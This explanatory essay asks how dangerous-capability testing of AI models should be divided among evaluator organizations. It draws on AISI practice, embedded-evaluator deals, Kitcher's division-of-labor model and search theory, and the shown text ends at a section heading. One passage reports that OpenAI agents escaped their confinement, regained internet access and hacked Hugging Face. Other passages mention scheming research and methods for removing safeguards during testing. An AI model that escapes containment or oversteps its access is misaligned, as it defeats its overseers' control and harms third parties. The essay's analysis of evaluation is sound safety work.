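# How to divide dangerous capability testing among many organizations

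## What is dangerous capability testing, and who does it?

Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks on its own or guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. A model that has never helped anyone attack a power company in ordinary use may still be able to, and the test is meant to find that out before an attacker does. AI developers run these tests, usually before they release a model, and so do government institutes, nonprofits and private firms, all of which are called "evaluators". The results help determine whether a developer releases a model and with which safeguards.

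### From threat to decision

A dangerous capability test starts from a threat. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the British government's first year of testing, describes the process. Staff write a risk model, which is a specific path from something the AI can do to harm in the world, with a particular kind of attacker in mind. They turn the steps of that path into tasks, try to get the AI's best performance on them, score the attempts, and compare the scores with a threshold above which someone ought to act. As of 2024, the Institute wanted to fix in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, but had not yet done so.

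Suppose testers want to know whether a model could let one person with modest skills break into a company's internal network. They build a simplified version of one from a few virtual machines with no connection to the internet, and on one machine they put a file containing a random string of characters, called the "flag". They give the model a command line on a different machine and tell it to find the string. Software called scaffolding passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the output and helps the model recover from errors. The model has to notice the other machine, work out what runs on it, find the weakness that the testers planted there, and use that weakness to read the file. The test puts no real system at risk, and it is easy to score because the model either submits the right string or does not.

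Testers can also give partial points for milestones, so that a model that finds the weakness but cannot use it scores above one that never notices the machine. Partial points let testers see that models are approaching a threshold before one crosses it. To interpret the scores, testers give the same task to human professionals or earlier models. The evaluator reports the result, and the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first or hold it back.

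One such task tests only a small part of a model's cyber ability. The Institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. In biology, where there is no flag to capture, testers rely on open-ended questions that a second AI model grades against experts' marking guides. They also use red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the AI with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. Both take a lot of human effort, and the Institute usually tried each red-teaming scenario only once.

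### What a failed attempt shows

A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, partly because the model may have failed by chance. If a model completes a task in 5 percent of attempts, the probability that twenty independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. An attacker who can make two hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, twenty straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 14 percent.

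More attempts will fix that, but they will not fix weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. A model may fail because the prompt was poor, because the scaffolding gave it no way to retry a command, or because it refused a request that a determined user could have talked it into. Someone with a better prompt can then succeed with the same model. The result is a missed capability, an ability that the model has but the test failed to show (a false negative, in statistical terms). The Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. Elicitation can also inflate scores if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, so the Institute keeps separate tasks for each.

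If testers miss a dangerous capability, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. If the developer has also published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot take them back. A false alarm causes delay, takes up experts' time, and may lead to restrictions that hinder legitimate users such as security researchers. Most of this is recoverable, because people recheck alarming results.

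The Institute's own procedure illustrates the asymmetry. It begins with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, staff spend one or two weeks testing manually. For large jumps in capability, they spend several weeks on full red teaming and sometimes run an uplift study. The manual work will usually expose a false alarm from the automated tests, but if the automated tests miss a capability, the inquiry ends there. The Institute did not know how far its automated tests could substitute for the slower, more labor-intensive ones, and listed this as an open problem.

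### Who tests

Developers test their own models first. Unlike outsiders, they have access to every version of the model, the training records and the people who built it. They also have a stake in the results. OpenAI gives this as a reason for inviting outside testers, whose work it describes as protection against "self-confirmation".

The UK government's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It has tested models for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack skills and the ability to act autonomously, and it tests the safeguards that developers build. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. The two had begun to set up joint testing by 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

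METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, especially how much they can do without human help. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risks. Commercial firms have also entered the field, including Accenture, a consultancy, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

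Testing teams can be very small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo announced six for its work inside OpenAI. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the people it checks, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since no law requires Anthropic to let METR in. Whether six people are too few depends on what they are supposed to find and who else is looking for it.

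### What is scarce

Outside evaluators are short of access as well as staff. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments still rely on publicly available products and information. This is a poor basis for a capability test, because an evaluator may record a refusal as an inability. The AI Security Institute asked developers for a "helpful-only" version of each model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further and talk regularly with the developer's own testers.

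Outside evaluators also have little time. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One developer chose "more than three weeks" and another "more than two weeks"; neither chose the option of more than five. The AI Security Institute would struggle to fit its full sequence, from automated tests to expert red teaming, into either period. To save time, it designs its experiments and drafts its reports before the model arrives, and it has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model.

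Apollo Research says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. By then the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, which a test of the finished model cannot reveal.

Few experts in biology or network intrusion also understand AI models, and a good risk model may need classified knowledge of real attackers. Evaluators must also protect the unreleased models and working methods for removing safeguards that they hold, so the Institute splits its staff into groups that see only what they need and uses code names for companies and tests. Evaluators must also contain the model during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform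 where people share AI models. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agents got around their confinement during work on an unreleased model, regained access to the internet and carried out over 17,000 actions in one weekend. A small nonprofit would struggle to build a test environment that could contain such a system, which is another reason to work on the developer's premises and accept its terms.

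### Who decides who tests what

Because developers own the models, they make most of the decisions about testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues describe the same arrangement through its contracts, which are usually bespoke and seldom public. New audit and licensing laws may change this, but in late 2026 giving testers access before release is still mostly voluntary. The AI Security Institute is a partial exception. It chooses its subjects based on the scale of possible harm, whether government has special knowledge, and whether the work would duplicate what others do. However, it too has relied on companies' cooperation to see a model early.

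The most ambitious attempt to widen access came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

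Anthropic was the first company to give this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it and would publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. This power is less than editorial control, but readers who cannot see the evidence have to take more on trust.

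A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research would look for signs that models covertly subvert their developers' control.
- METR would search for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, would review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception.
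- Goodfire would analyze the insides of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows in unusual detail what a developer will and will not give an outsider. Most of the pilot concerns what models tend to do rather than what they are able to do, but its terms are still relevant to capability testing. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. Transluce takes no payment. It controls its own report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may tell the public what OpenAI refused. Transluce says none of this is comparable to employee-like access.

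Critics said the same of the whole program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

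Within three weeks the argument had moved to the study's scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a four-month study covering training, evaluation and internal use. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access OpenAI had intended and said that talks were continuing. It is not yet clear who is right. On either account, what Apollo's six people can study depends on the access OpenAI gives them.

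Negotiated access, then, shapes the present division of testing work more than any judgment about where another team would find the most. Four teams with three weeks to test the same unreleased model could divide the work in several ways. They could split the list of dangerous capabilities so that exactly one team examines each item. They could specialize, with each team keeping to one kind of risk or one method across models and getting better at it. Or all four could repeat the same cyber test in the hope that one team catches what another missed, accepting that no one will get to biology. If they repeat the test, they could compare notes from the first day or work separately until each has its own answer. The right choice depends on how often a single team misses something and whether the other teams would have missed it too.

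## When should a group divide its people among rival methods?

Teams that agree on which capability to test for may still have to choose how to look for it. They could write better prompts or train the model further before they test it. Even if everyone thinks prompts are more likely to work, it is often a mistake for the whole group to work on prompts.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess at the structure and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any single chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it.

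Each of them reasonably chose the method most likely to succeed, but the group needed someone on the other method in case the favorite failed. Kitcher also gives a real case from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Perhaps the evidence of the time was against drift, but geology benefited from having a few people work on it.

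### Kitcher's return function

Kitcher describes each method by its return function, which gives the probability that the method succeeds when n people work on it:

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

The p on the right is the chance that the method works at all, and the probability can't exceed it however many people join. The number k sets how quickly the probability approaches p as people join, and e is the constant 2.718. The probability is zero when nobody works on the method, and each new person raises it by less than the one before.

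Now take two methods with ceilings p1 and p2, the same k, and N people in all. If n people use the first method, N − n use the second, and the group wants the n that makes the total chance of success as large as possible. At that point one more person would add equally much to either method, so p1·e^(−kn) = p2·e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

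The group should divide if ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN. Otherwise everyone should use the better method. A group is therefore more likely to meet the condition for dividing if it is large or if its two methods are almost equally good.

Suppose ten evaluation teams want to find out whether a model can break into a company's network. Prompting has a ceiling of 0.5, meaning that if the model has the ability, there is an even chance that prompts can bring it out at all. Retraining, which means further training on hacking tasks, has a ceiling of 0.3. (The figures are invented.) With k = 0.3, the formula gives n = 5.85, so about six teams should work on prompting and four on retraining. Their chance of finding the ability is about 0.63, against 0.48 if all ten use prompts. If nine teams are already prompting, a tenth would add less than 0.01 to the chance of success by joining them, but almost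 0.08 by working on retraining.

With k = 0.05, the formula gives n = 10.1, so all ten teams should use prompts. Even after nine teams have worked on prompting, enough work remains that the tenth adds slightly more there than it would by starting on retraining. With twelve teams, the twelfth should switch to retraining.

| Teams on prompting | Teams on retraining | Chance of success if k = 0.3 | Chance of success if k = 0.05 |
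|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.590 | 0.193 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.617 | 0.189 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.627 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.621 | 0.177 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.285 | 0.118 |

The exact split matters little. With k = 0.3, any split between five-five and seven-three gives a chance of success within about 0.01 of the best. Not splitting lowers the chance by 0.15, or about a quarter. The opposite mistake, splitting six to four when k is only 0.05, lowers it by 0.013, or about 7 percent of an already small chance. A split also protects the group if it has misjudged the methods. If retraining had the ceiling of 0.5 and prompting the ceiling of 0.3, the six-to-four split would still succeed with probability 0.60, compared with 0.29 for ten teams on prompting.

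The calculation adds the two probabilities, which is correct only if the two methods cannot both succeed. Kitcher made this assumption to simplify the algebra and wrote that similar conclusions follow without it. It is false for capability tests, because prompting and retraining may both bring out the same ability. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, six to four is still the best split, but the chance of success is 0.54 and the gain from splitting shrinks to 0.06. If retraining can work only where prompting can too, splitting gains nothing and all ten teams should use prompts. A less promising method is therefore worth a team's time only if it can sometimes reveal abilities that the more promising one cannot.

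### What k means for testing

A single team reaches 1 − e^(−k) of a method's ceiling, which is 26 percent when k is 0.3 and 5 percent when k is 0.05. An automated test that anyone can run has a high k, because one competent team gets most of what the test can give. Red teaming by biologists probably has a low k, because each specialist has time for only a few of the many possible scenarios.

Software usability testing, in which people look for faults in a program's design, provides data for estimating k. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted a curve of the same form as Kitcher's to 11 studies. One evaluator or test user had a 31 percent chance of finding a given problem on average, with a range of 12 to 58 percent. These figures correspond to a k of about 0.37, with a range of roughly 0.13 to 0.87. At every value in that range,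 the ten teams in the example should divide. But k may differ in capability testing. Nielsen and Landauer list several reasons for the wide variation in their data, including the method, how polished the program already is and the skill of the evaluators. People who knew both usability and the type of program found the most problems. A hidden capability may also take weeks to bring out, so k could well be lower in capability testing than in usability testing.

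The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how test results change with another kind of effort, the computing a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that success on its narrow cyber tasks rose steadily with the budget. About 8 percent of the tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more (a token is a word or part of a word). On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra computing is not the same as extra teams, but in either case, evaluators who keep adding effort to a test like HealthBench will learn almost nothing more and would do better to move on to a different test.

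Engineers who look for software bugs face the same choice between more effort and more variety. They use fuzzers, programs that feed other programs large numbers of unusual inputs to make them fail. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* conditionally predicts that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Kitcher's formula would imply this if each fuzzer has a high k and finds bugs that the others miss.

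### When small teams achieve little

In Kitcher's exponential function, the first person on a method always adds the most. Some methods are different. One engineer with a week may get nowhere with retraining, while five with the right equipment get most of the way. Kitcher describes these methods with an S-shaped function, in which the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly once enough people have joined, and levels off when the method has all the people it can use. If s is the number of people at which it levels off, and x = n/s, then

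p(n) = p(3x² − 2x³) for n below s, and p(n) = p from there on.

Kitcher writes s as kN, where a small k means that a method needs few people. In the exponential function, a small k means that it needs many.

If five teams are enough for each method in the example, the group should split five to five and reach both ceilings, for a total chance of 0.8. If a method needs all ten, the group should put everyone on prompting, for a chance of 0.5. Splitting five to five would lower this to 0.4. An even split is a much worse mistake here than under the exponential function, because it can leave both methods with too few teams to make progress.

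Some capability tests seem to require a minimum amount of effort before any attempt succeeds. AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An AISI study of seven benchmarks, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Short attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least on tasks where the model works step by step in a lasting environment, such as a computer's file system. Ten teams that each spend three days on a long intrusion task may therefore all fail where one team with a month would succeed.

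Thresholds also make it harder for a group to divide by itself. Kitcher suggested that selfish scientists might do better than high-minded ones, because people who want a prize avoid crowded fields. Suppose that whichever method succeeds, each team using it has an equal chance of the prize. With the exponential function and k = 0.3, the ten teams would settle at seven on prompting and three on retraining, which is almost the best split. (Michael Strevens later developed this idea into a defense of giving all the credit to whoever finishes first.)

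Suppose a method's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as more teams work on it, five teams are enough for each method, and all ten have started on prompting. Each team has a 5 percent chance of the prize. A team that left alone for retraining would have about 3 percent, so nobody leaves. If three left together, each of the three would have about 6.5 percent and none would gain by going back. The group's chance of success would rise from 50 to 69 percent. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move several people at once. The head of a testing institute can do this too, but six separate nonprofits with a few staff each would have to agree to move together.

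### What the teams would need to know

Kitcher's prize hunters can choose well only if they know each method's return function and how many people are using it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argued that scientists seldom know either, and used simulations to see how much this lack of knowledge matters.

One simulation placed 500 scientists on a square, 35 units on each side, whose opposite edges joined so that nobody was near a border. The distance between two scientists represented how much contact they had, and each could see what colleagues within a certain radius were doing. The scientists chose between two projects with the same ceiling and the same reward, but one needed more people to reach its ceiling. Each scientist in turn counted the visible colleagues on each project, estimated how much one more person would add, and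 joined the project where the gain was larger.

The scientists divided as Kitcher's and Strevens's theory predicts when they could all see one another. As the radius within which they could see others shrank, they moved to the easier project. At 12 units, where each could see about 37 percent of the square, a majority worked on the easier project, although a group that large should have put more people on the harder one. Below 7 units, or about 13 percent of the square, nobody worked on the harder project, because each scientist who could see only 60 of 500 colleagues thought the easier project was short of people and joined it.

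In a second simulation, the scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how difficult the projects were. Although their estimates were right on average, between 1 and 7 percent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much they disagreed, and almost 12 percent did when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 scientists, the error was always toward the easier project. With 50, about 17 percent erred toward the harder one, so it is hard to predict which way a small group of evaluators would err.

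Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a ceiling of 0.5 could mean. A method either can reveal the answer or it can't, so the number must be someone's degree of confidence, and people will differ. In reply to a similar worry, Kitcher had said that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method, and that the exact probabilities idealize this sense. A rough sense may be enough to choose a split, because the chance of success changes little between five-five and seven-three. Unlike scientists with a unique problem, evaluators use the same few methods on one model after another, so they can count how often each method has found something that the others missed. But this record will go out of date. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones did, so last year's results may understate what more effort would find this year.

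AI evaluators often don't disclose what they are working on, which makes the objection about who is working on what harder to meet than one would expect in such a small field. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that the members of a small, close field may know what everyone is doing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had run 68 percent of them internally, and the study could count only disclosed work. An outside team that wants to avoid repeating a developer's test may have no way to learn about it.

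Public benchmarks show how uneven the resulting coverage can be. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found that 9,502 benchmark questions, 81 percent of those about capabilities, tested the handling of several kinds of media, such as text and images. Only 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned AI research or self-replication. This imbalance may be the drift that Muldoon and Weisberg simulated, since questions about images are much easier to write than a test of whether a model can copy itself to another server, but commercial demand could also explain it. The gap has since narrowed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists six benchmarks mainly about autonomy and control, one of which covers self-replication. It counts benchmarks rather than questions, so it is hard to tell how much effort has moved.

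### Information about effort and information about results

The scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations never learn whether a project is going well. When they can see less of what others are doing, they go wrong because they don't know who is working on what, by which method and with how many people. Kitcher's formula requires this information about effort, rather than information about results. A team that knows the return functions and sees nine others on prompting can work out that it should try retraining, even if none of the nine has reported any findings.

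Evaluators can therefore share their plans without sharing their findings. A team could announce that it will spend four weeks retraining a model on intrusion tasks, and keep its findings to itself until the others have finished. OpenAI did something similar in November 2026 when it named its four outside assessors and their subjects before they had results to report. A system card includes both plans and findings, but it usually comes out with the model, too late for anyone to change plans for testing before release.

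People also use the two kinds of information differently, as in a better-known simulation. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated scientists searching a landscape where each point was a way of doing research and its height was the value of the results. "Followers" moved toward the best results their neighbors had found, while "mavericks" avoided places others had already visited. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) reports that 400 mavericks explored 90 percent of the worthwhile approaches, while 400 followers explored only 17 percent.

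That result does not hold up, so it is not strong evidence for telling people about effort but not results. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports programming errors in two of the three search strategies, which accounted for much of the apparent benefit of mixing them. It concludes that whether dividing the work helps depends on features of the landscape that may be unknowable. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) notes that such models could not test empirically which mix of strategies suits which problem, and proposes testing this with large populations of AI research agents.

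The case for sharing information about effort is stronger, because a team that doesn't know what the others are working on can't avoid duplicating their work. But a team that shares its plans may also reveal some of its results. If it had planned to spend two weeks on biology and then asks for six, the others can guess that it has found something.

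## How much does a second team add by testing the same thing?

When two teams share their plans, they may find that both intend to test the same model for the same ability. One could switch to something else, but then nobody will notice if the other misses the ability. The value of a second test depends largely on whether the two teams tend to miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of repeated tests

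Let q be the probability that one team finds a capability that the model really has. If m teams test for it independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 0.6, one team finds the capability with probability 0.60, two with 0.84 and three with 0.94.

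Real teams are seldom fully independent. They may all use scaffolding that cuts off long outputs, or all assume that a model that refuses a task can't do it. Say there is a 30 percent chance that a shared blind spot of this kind makes every team miss the capability. For one team's overall chance to stay at 0.6, it must succeed with probability 0.6/0.7, or 6/7, when there is no blind spot. The chance that at least one of m teams succeeds is then

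0.7 × (1 − (1/7)^m)

Two teams reach only 0.69, and adding more teams cannot raise this above 0.70. The second team now adds 0.09 instead of 0.24, although each team alone is as good as before.

| Teams | Chance of finding a real capability, independent teams | The same, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot | Chance of at least one false alarm, at 5% per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
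| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

A blind spot also makes a clean result less reassuring. If testers start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model has the ability, one test that fails to find it lowers that chance to 29 percent (ignoring false alarms). A second, independent failure lowers it to 14 percent. With the blind spot, the second failure lowers it only to 24 percent, and a hundred more would lower it only to 23 percent.

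The last column of the table shows how repetition raises the risk of a false alarm. A team may credit a model with an ability it lacks, for instance because the answer to a task was in the model's training data. If each team makes such a mistake 5 percent of the time and any one of three teams can raise the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 percent. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut this to under 1 percent. But if the teams are independent, it would also cut the chance of finding a real capability from 0.94 to 0.65, hardly better than one team alone. Because missed capabilities usually do more lasting damage than false alarms, it is better to let any team raise the alarm and then have another team try to reproduce its result. This is much quicker than a fresh search, since the first team can share its prompts and transcripts.

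### Repeat the test or test something new?

The second team could instead look for a danger that nobody has tested for yet. Let a be the probability that the model has the capability the first team is testing for, and b the probability that it has the untested one. The two are equally severe, and a test of either costs the same and finds a real capability with probability q. A repeat adds something only if the model has the first capability, the first team misses it and the second finds it, which has probability a(1 − q)q. A test for the other capability succeeds with probability bq. Repeating is therefore better when

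a(1 − q) > b

With a = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the left side is 0.2. If b is 0.1, the second team should repeat the test, which has a 12 percent chance of adding a discovery, compared with 6 percent for testing for the other danger. If b is 0.3, the team should test for the other danger, because the chance of a discovery there rises to 18 percent and repeating the test still offers 12 percent. If the dangers differ in severity, each side can be multiplied by the severity of its danger.

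This comparison is for a team that must choose before the first team has finished. If the second team can wait, and the first team finds the capability, the second should test for the new danger. If the first team doesn't find it, the probability that the model has it falls from a to a(1 − q)/(1 − aq), which is 0.29 in the example, and the second team should repeat the test if this is greater than b. Since b is 0.25, a team that knows the first test failed should repeat it, even though a team choosing in advance should test for the new danger. Waiting raises the expected number of capabilities found only from 0.45 to 0.465, which would rarely justify a delay when a team has just three weeks with a model.

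A shared blind spot changes the choice much more. It replaces the 1 − q in the rule with the chance that a team fails when there is no blind spot, which is 1/7 in the example. The second team should then repeat the test only if b is below 0.07, compared with 0.2 when the teams are independent.

The rule comes from search theory, which Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group during the Second World War. Koopman (1957) completed a three-part unclassified account of it. In his simplest model, a target lies in one of two regions, and a searcher divides a fixed amount of effort between them. The chance of detecting the target in a region has the same form as Kitcher's return function, and its ceiling is the probability that the target is there. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*,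 derives the solution. Like Kitcher's, it has a threshold below which the less likely region gets no effort. Richardson adds that good search plans typically search the most likely areas again as they expand.

In a search made up of separate looks, the best next look is the one with the highest chance of success per unit of time. Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021) credit this result to David Blackwell in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*. The searcher should choose the place where p(1 − q)^m·q/t is largest. Here p is the initial probability that the object is in that place, q is the chance that a look finds it if it is there, m is the number of looks there that have failed, and t is the time another look takes. With equal q and t, a second look at a place with initial probability a is better than a first look at a place with initial probability b if a(1 − q) > b. Blackwell's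 searcher is looking for a single object, so failing to find it in one place makes every other place more likely, and the comparison is the same whether or not the searcher waits for the result. But a model can have both dangerous capabilities or neither, and a cyber test that finds nothing need not make a biological danger more likely.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, used this reasoning (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*). Two ships listened for the flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. If the beacons were silent, a third ship with the same equipment would have heard nothing either. Two sonar searches of the seabed also failed. French investigators then asked Stone's team for a map of where the wreck might be. For each failed search, the team multiplied the probability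 of each possible location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. Places already searched became less likely but stayed on the map. In April 2011, searchers using the map found the wreck within a week, near the center of the original search area.

Stone's team had to rely partly on judgment for its probabilities, and evaluators would also have to guess a, b and q. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that when such guesses are wrong, a plan that merges several people's guesses into one can have a lower true chance of success than a combination of plans based on each person's guesses. The paper also proves that the true chance of success approaches one as search time grows without limit. Evaluators can't count on this, because a test with a blind spot will fail however often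 they repeat it.

### Copying a test or designing another

Whether a second team shares the first team's blind spots depends partly on what it repeats. It can rerun the same test, with the same tasks, prompts and software, or design its own test for the same danger.

An exact copy of the first team's test is good at catching errors of execution. The first team may have left a safeguard switched on, a machine may have crashed halfway through, or the model may have failed by chance, and none of these is likely to happen again in the same way. But a copy repeats errors of design, such as scaffolding that never shows the model its error messages, or a task that requires an obscure tool a real attacker would not need. Only a team that makes different choices can avoid these. In the numerical example, if the blind spot lies in the design of the test, a copy raises the chance of finding the capability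 from 0.60 to 0.69, while a new design whose misses are independent of the first's raises it to 0.84.

Designing a new test takes more work than repeating the first team's, and when the results differ, it may take weeks to work out why. Repeating the test is the quickest way to check a surprising success, but a different test is usually more informative after a failure.

Engineers have a similar problem with backup systems. Duplicate parts protect a machine against wear because they seldom wear out at the same time, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that redundancy does not automatically give the same protection against software design mistakes. Redundancy can fail in hardware too. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed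 because one kind of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Do independent programmers make the same mistakes?

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, tested a popular idea for making critical software safer. Several teams would write the same program separately, the programs would run side by side, and the system would use the majority answer. The calculations behind this idea assumed that the programs would fail independently.

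Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had been heavily checked.

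Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer used angles to check whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working far apart had not kept the students from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are simply harder and different people go wrong there for the same reasons. They did not think that ambiguous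 instructions were to blame.

A second program still helped a lot. The failure counts that Knight and Leveson published imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2 percent of the time. (One program, which mostly failed alone, caused half of all the failures. Without it, the figure is at most 4 percent.) Both figures are far above the average failure rate of 0.07 percent, so the calculations based on independence were badly wrong. Yet the second program was right in at least 96 percent of the cases where the first failed. Evaluators should not expect to do this well, because they probably miss hidden capabilities much more often than these programs failed.

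In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original instructions to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even among pairs of faulty programs written by different coding systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these failures came from one geometric error, in which the programs drew a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

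Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they concluded that the method is useful. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Voting did little about the common error. At the 95th percentile of failures, single programs failed 429 times and groups failed 419 times.

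### Do usability teams find the same problems?

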